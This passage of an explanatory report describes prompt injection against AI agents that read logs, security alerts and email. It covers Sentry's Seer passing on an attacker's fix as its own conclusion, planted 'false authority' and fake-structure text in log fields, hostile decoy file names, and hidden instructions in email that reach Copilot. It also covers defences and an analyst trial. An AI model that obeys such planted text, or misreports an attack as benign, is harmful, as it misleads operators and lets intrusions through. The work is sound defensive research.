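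In the Sentry version of the August attack, Sentry's AI assistant, Seer, read a false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then trusted it. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore give the checker the original evidence, with outsiders' text marked, and not just the first model's summary.

None of these accounts names the model that Claude Code was using. The published tests that do name their models include none released after April 2026, so it is unknown how well newer models resist a plausible false diagnosis. The researchers told SC Media that the pattern was "a design reality" that the affected platforms can't remove at their end, because recording what visitors send is part of their function.

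### Signed records with free text set aside

AIOpsShield cleans up existing logs, whereas *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes replacing them with records designed for agents. Each record uses a fixed format to state a fact, such as a program's change from "ready" to "degraded", a measurement, or a dependency between two programs. Free text, such as an error message that quotes text from a visitor, is stored separately. The agent sees only a reference and must request the text, which comes with a warning that it is untrusted.

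The records are also verifiable. The program that produces them groups them into batches, signs each batch and links it to the one before:

R_k = H(B_k, R_{k−1})

B_k is the content of batch k, R_k is its fingerprint, and H is a hash function. If anything in the input to H changes, it produces a completely different fingerprint. If somebody alters or deletes batch 7, its fingerprint no longer matches the one included in batch 8. The most recent batches have no later batch to check them against, so the system regularly stores the latest fingerprint somewhere else in case they are deleted. The system detected all 500 changes that He and Yu made to stored records.

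This also lets an agent distinguish "no errors occurred" from "some records are missing". In 60 tests, agents had to say whether a healthy program had suffered faults during an incident elsewhere. They wrongly blamed it in about 27% of cases with conventional telemetry and in none with the new records. The guarantee covers only events that the monitoring was set up to record.

He and Yu then planted 50 prompt injections. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, obeyed 39 of them in plain text logs and 31 in conventional structured logs, but none in the new format. In 48 of the 50 trials with the new format, the agent never requested the free text, so nearly all the protection came from keeping that text separate. The other two trials are too few to show much about whether the warning would protect an agent that did read it.

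He and Yu quote only one planted text, an ordinary injection that orders the agent to report that everything is healthy. Such orders failed completely against Pasquini and colleagues' agents, so it is surprising that they worked so often here, including on GPT-4o. He and Yu don't test a plausible false diagnosis, although separating the planted text from the agent's other input should stop that attack too, as long as the agent doesn't open the separated text.

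A signature doesn't guarantee that quoted text is true, or that a log entry from a compromised laptop is. Against an outsider who types a false diagnosis into a form, separating out the free text matters more than the cryptography. An owner could therefore get much of the benefit from AIOpsShield's labels and avoid the main practical obstacle to He and Yu's design, which is having to rewrite every application to produce new records.

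The results support the idea that agents rarely need text written by outsiders. Using the new records and a service that selects the relevant ones, the Claude agent found the cause of a fault in 46 seconds on average, compared with 184 seconds using conventional structured logs. Its diagnoses were also more accurate.

### Checking the repair instead of the text

An owner can also limit what a misled agent can do. Shah recommends letting an agent read data freely, requiring a person to approve changes, and blocking unrestricted commands and changes to access rights altogether. Tenet recommends denying agents outbound network access by default, which would stop them from downloading an attacker's code or sending data out.

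Some checks can stop a harmful repair even when nobody recognises the attack and the false diagnosis is convincing, because they apply to the repair itself. A rule that software may come only from an approved list of sources would block the malicious source in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. A rule against installing versions with known security flaws would block the downgrade, and one against turning off encryption would block at least some of the weakened settings.

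They can also block a good repair. When a new version of a program crashes every server, the quickest remedy may be to return to the previous version, even if it has a known flaw. A person should be able to approve that exception after checking the cause in records that outsiders can't write to. Having the agent log each stage of its diagnosis separately also helps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that did this in four stages, so its operators could find the stage that had gone wrong and rerun the work from there with a correction.

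## Language models that read attackers' text in security logs and email

Security teams also use language models to decide which warnings deserve a person's attention. In a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's network for intrusions, a model may label alerts as harmless or malicious, summarise the logs behind an incident, or judge an email that an employee has reported as suspicious. Many of these models can't change anything on the network, so the danger is a wrong verdict rather than a harmful repair of the kind a misled operations agent can carry out. The worst error is usually to label an attack as safe, because nobody may look at it again.

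### Sorting more alerts than people can read

Security teams turn to language models because of the volume of alerts. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), analysts in large operations face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible share are real intrusions. Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, surveyed 1,450 security specialists in February 2026. Their organisations received almost 3,000 alerts a day on average and left 63% of them unprocessed, according to Antipov's *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026).

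*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model on such a queue. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the user's role and usual working hours. It closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue.

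Whether this is acceptable depends on what would happen without the model. The average organisation in the survey processes 37% of its alerts. If it picked them at random, it would see about 37% of the alerts that showed an attack. The model kept 47% to 64% of those alerts in a queue short enough to read in full. This is better than random selection, but real teams presumably read the most serious alerts first. The comparison also assumes that the model's errors are accidental, when an attacker may be able to write text that makes the model close a particular alert. An attacker can't easily choose which alerts a busy analyst skips.

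The choice of model greatly affects accuracy even without an attacker's text. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms in two data sets and identified most of the real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, recognised only 14 of 30 false alarms in one data set and judged 51% of its alerts correctly overall.

### The attack and its excuse in one request

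Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, argue that security logs contain attackers' text by design. A web server's log automatically records requests from anyone probing the server for weaknesses, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page has to hope that the victim's model will read the page. The same request can carry both an attack and a sentence that presents the attack as harmless. The attacker needs no password and only has to know that a model will read the log at some point.

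The argument is too strong for logs as a whole, because most records come from ordinary users, but it holds for the records that matter most, those of the attacks themselves. Browsers do not normally send notes from the security team, so text in a browser field claiming that the request is harmless is evidence of an attack. As a defence, a separate program could look for such text before the model reads anything.

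For each test, Pandey and Bhujang generated 200 log records, 120 of them malicious. The attacks included attempts to break into a database, guess passwords and smuggle data out through DNS lookups. They added planted text to one field of each malicious record, then had GPT-4o-mini label the records, summarise them or recommend a response.

The attacks used four kinds of text. The first was a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, and the second was an order disguised as encoded data. The third made a false claim of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from a security administrator. The fourth imitated the structure of the model's input, with a fake end to the log followed by a fake verdict.

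The orders mostly failed. Plain ones never changed a label and affected at most 15% of summaries, and those disguised as code always failed. These failures serve as a control because they show that the model could recognise the underlying attacks. The table gives the success rates of the other two kinds. Success means that the model gave a "benign" label, wrote a summary that left out or played down the attack or accepted the planted verdict, or recommended doing nothing.

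| Task | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and word filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
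| Response | Fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, probably because the model has to choose what to mention. The model rarely labelled an attack benign outright. More often it left the attack out, softened the description or concluded that nobody needed to act. One summary described an obvious attempt to break into a database as routine application traffic. A monitor that searched the summaries for a "benign" verdict would miss nearly all the successful attacks.

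### Three partial defences

"Marked fields" means the researchers wrapped each field in labelled tags and told the model the contents were untrusted. The word filter also replaced phrases that looked like planted instructions. "Fixed answers" restricted the model to prepared labels or sentences.

Across all tasks and all four kinds of text, the average success rate of attacks fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% with the three defences. These averages understate the risk because two of the four kinds hardly ever worked. An attacker who used only the other two would succeed about 50% of the time against no defence and 24% against fixed answers.

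Restricting the model to fixed answers also made one result worse. With marked fields alone, false authority changed 15% of labels. Adding fixed answers raised this to 33%, a difference too large to put down to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that having only two labels to choose from made the model favour "benign", but they describe giving it three. The results cover only the malicious records, so they don't show whether the defences caused more false alarms on the 80 harmless ones.

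Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the fields that support any "benign" verdict, and that it never recommend inaction without evidence a program can check. This would help most if the model had to cite fields the attacker can't write, such as the amount of data the server sent back, rather than fields like the browser's description of itself, which the attacker can write.

Pandey and Bhujang's experiment used one older model and artificial logs, and such results go out of date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier research on prompt injection, predicted that plain instructions would change 92% of labels, but in the real test they changed 0%. The rates they measured may be an equally poor guide to current models. Success also varies by model, and ranged from 0% to 86% in the LogJack tests of operations agents.

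### Decoys that invite attackers to write

A decoy in a cloud system might be a storage folder that has a tempting name but isn't used by any legitimate program. Any access to it is suspicious, so it causes few false alarms. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, published in July 2026, a language-model agent investigates when such a folder is accessed, fetching related records and writing a report for an analyst.

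The decoy gives attackers a better chance of getting their text to the model. An attacker who suspects that a folder is bait and has write access to it can upload a file whose name is a false explanation or an instruction. The record of an upload elsewhere in the account would be one of thousands an hour, but the decoy sends this one straight to the agent. The agent's report might then repeat the attacker's version of events or contain invented clues, and an analyst may believe it because earlier reports were accurate. The file name might also lead the agent to use its tools outside the investigation.

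The design reduces this risk partly by limiting what the agent looks at. It links records only through values that the provider supplied, and it builds the prompt for the final report only from details the agent observed. The rule about the prompt is mainly there to prevent invention, since a model that has to fill in ten fields with evidence for only six will tend to make up plausible answers for the other four.

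For text written by outsiders, the paper also specifies limiting its length, neutralising special characters, marking where it begins and ends, and telling the model that it is data. The paper acknowledges that the prototype does none of this and that these steps are needed before real use. The agent fully reconstructed nine of ten test scenarios, such as listing, reading and deleting files, within four to five minutes. Those results are little evidence of how it would cope with a hostile file name.

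The last two steps are much the same as Pandey and Bhujang's marked fields, which still let 11% to 75% of the effective attacks through. A length limit should help more, although an attacker can fit a false note from the security team on one line. A fixed rule that sends every contact with a decoy to a person, whatever the report concludes, would be stronger. Decoys raise so few alarms that a team can probably check them all. An attacker could touch the decoy repeatedly to wear the staff down, but each contact would reveal which stolen account the attacker was using.

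### Almost 10,000 attempts by email

A sender may plant text in an email to influence either the filter that judges the message or the recipient's AI assistant. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains how such an attack works against Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The sender hides instructions in the body or an attachment, and Microsoft's search system indexes them. When the recipient later asks Copilot a question, Copilot may retrieve the hidden instructions and follow them, even if the recipient never opened the message.

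Touil reported on 26 November 2026 that, by Microsoft's count, Microsoft Defender had caught almost 10,000 email prompt-injection attempts in four weeks. The count doesn't show how many attempts the filter missed, how many catches were false positives, or whether any of the messages would have worked. It is also small by the standards of email crime, since for each injection attempt Microsoft detects roughly 4,000 of the forged business-service messages described earlier. But the count probably leaves out many mailboxes, because the filter runs by default only for customers on the more expensive plans.

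Microsoft announced in *MC1422060*, a notice to customers dated 9 July 2026, that Defender would classify such messages as "High Confidence Phish", the category for the most obvious phishing, and quarantine them automatically. Microsoft later moved the general release from early September to early October (Microsoft, 2026).

Quarantine seems the right action here. A warning at the top of the message would help a human reader, but Copilot might still retrieve the text below it. Rejecting the message would leave the recipient with nothing to recover after a false positive. False positives are likely, because a security newsletter may quote a planted instruction to explain it. An outsider could perhaps cause one deliberately by typing such an instruction into a supplier's contact form. If the supplier's automatic reply quotes the form, it would carry the instruction to a customer, whose filter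 might quarantine the supplier's mail.

Administrators can make exceptions, but the forged DocuSign messages showed the risk of doing so. Shared mailboxes are another weak point because Copilot can read any that the user has permission to open, including a public enquiries address. Office 365 for IT Pros therefore argues that these mailboxes need the more expensive licence too. Organisations without that licence can use a separate rule that stops Copilot from drawing on external email, including messages already in the mailbox, but Copilot can then no longer help with customers' emails.

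*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Microsoft (2026) searched for instructions written in invisible characters and found that phishers were using the same characters to get words past mail filters. This can work if the characters break up a word in the text the filter processes but don't change how the word looks to the reader. Blocking every message that contains these characters would also block legitimate messages, because the Scottish flag emoji uses them.

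### How a model justifies "not malicious"

Microsoft also sells a Phishing Triage Agent, which judges messages that employees report. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) includes two of the agent's explanations. In one, the agent called a message malicious because it contained a fake DocuSign notice with a link to an unrelated domain. In the other, it cleared a marketing email, citing the sender's domain, the branding, the unsubscribe options and the lack of suspicious requests.

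The second explanation is sensible, but a phisher can supply nearly everything it relies on. Anyone can copy a company's branding and add an unsubscribe link. Spammers have long padded their messages with innocent words, but here the sender has to supply plausible reasons instead of common vocabulary. Pandey and Bhujang tested log records and a different model, so their success rates don't carry over to such an agent. Their distinction between orders and false authority is still worth testing on mail, where a false statement that the IT department has already approved the message would look less out of place than in a web request.

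### Analysts who were told "safe"

An organisation's staff may not catch the model's mistakes. Antipov claims that analysts given a neural network's verdict of "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without advice. The claim probably comes from Bono's trial, whose figures match closely.

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested the company's agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious first in the queue. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

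The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to introduce errors. For ten malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one of these ten emails. Among analysts who saw the false verdict, 46% missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52).

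The analysts had reasons beyond carelessness to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that these verdicts were 95% correct, which was true of their queues. They earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one point for a harmless one. By the rule given earlier for when to block, an analyst should call a message malicious only if the chance that it is malicious is above 1 in 5. After a "not malicious" verdict, that chance was 1 in 20, so the analyst needed fairly strong evidence to disagree. The payment also rewarded speed.

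The agent's advice also prevented many false alarms. When it correctly cleared a message, 86% of the analysts who saw its verdict agreed, while 65% of the control group judged the message harmless. If the agent cleared 100 messages and 5 were malicious, unaided analysts would raise about 33 false alarms and miss 0.9 attacks, while analysts who saw the verdicts would raise 13 and miss 2.3. The advice therefore prevents about 14 false alarms for each extra missed attack, which is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

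These odds change if an attacker can produce false "safe" verdicts on purpose, because the 5 in 100 is then no longer fixed. The trial didn't test that. Each analyst also saw only one false "safe" verdict, on an email that the agent had found easy to identify. The mistakes the agent makes without being manipulated probably involve harder messages, on which unaided analysts would do worse too.

### Whether to drop the second look

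With the agent's real verdicts, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculates that they would still find 3.1 times as many if the agent were right only 80% of the time and a fifth of the mail were malicious. But both figures apply only if nobody reviews the messages the agent clears, which is how the product already worked. Not reviewing those messages accounted for about 83% of the gain in each case.

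Bono supports this arrangement, arguing that analysts mostly agree with a "not malicious" verdict anyway, so their review adds little. That argument is reasonable for accidental errors by an accurate agent, but poor when an attacker is trying to produce that verdict. In the trial, 54% of the analysts who saw a false "safe" verdict still caught the attack. Analysts would not get that chance if the agent closed such messages by itself.

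Other evidence also favours AI assistance but is less informative about wrong verdicts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts with and without one vendor's product, Dropzone AI, in simulated investigations. Analysts with the product were 45% faster in one scenario and 61% faster in the other, Virtualization Review (2025) reports. Their accuracy was 97% in the first scenario, against 86% for analysts without it, and 85% against 81% in the second.

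*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed an AI companion in a working security operations centre and concluded that the analysts stayed vigilant. They rejected its verdict outright on seven tickets, all of which the companion had labelled malicious and the analysts closed as benign. Only one of the seven verdicts was a clear error by the companion, which had treated a link to background reading about some malware as evidence that the malware was present. This fits Bono's trial, in which analysts checked "malicious" verdicts about as carefully as people without the agent did. The seven rejections don't show that analysts would notice a false "benign" verdict.

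Practitioners seem to know the danger of relying too much on language models. Those interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked it above hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. One wanted models tuned to favour false positives. Many were willing to adopt the tools anyway, citing pressure from competitors.

A team could keep most of the saving by having analysts judge a random sample of the cleared messages before they see the agent's verdict. In Bono's trial, people who judged messages first caught 83% of the attacks that carried a false "safe" verdict for the other group. A 5% sample would catch only about 4% of single, targeted messages, so it can't replace other defences. But it would show the team how often the agent is wrong, and a campaign that sent the same trick to hundreds of employees would probably appear in the sample within days.
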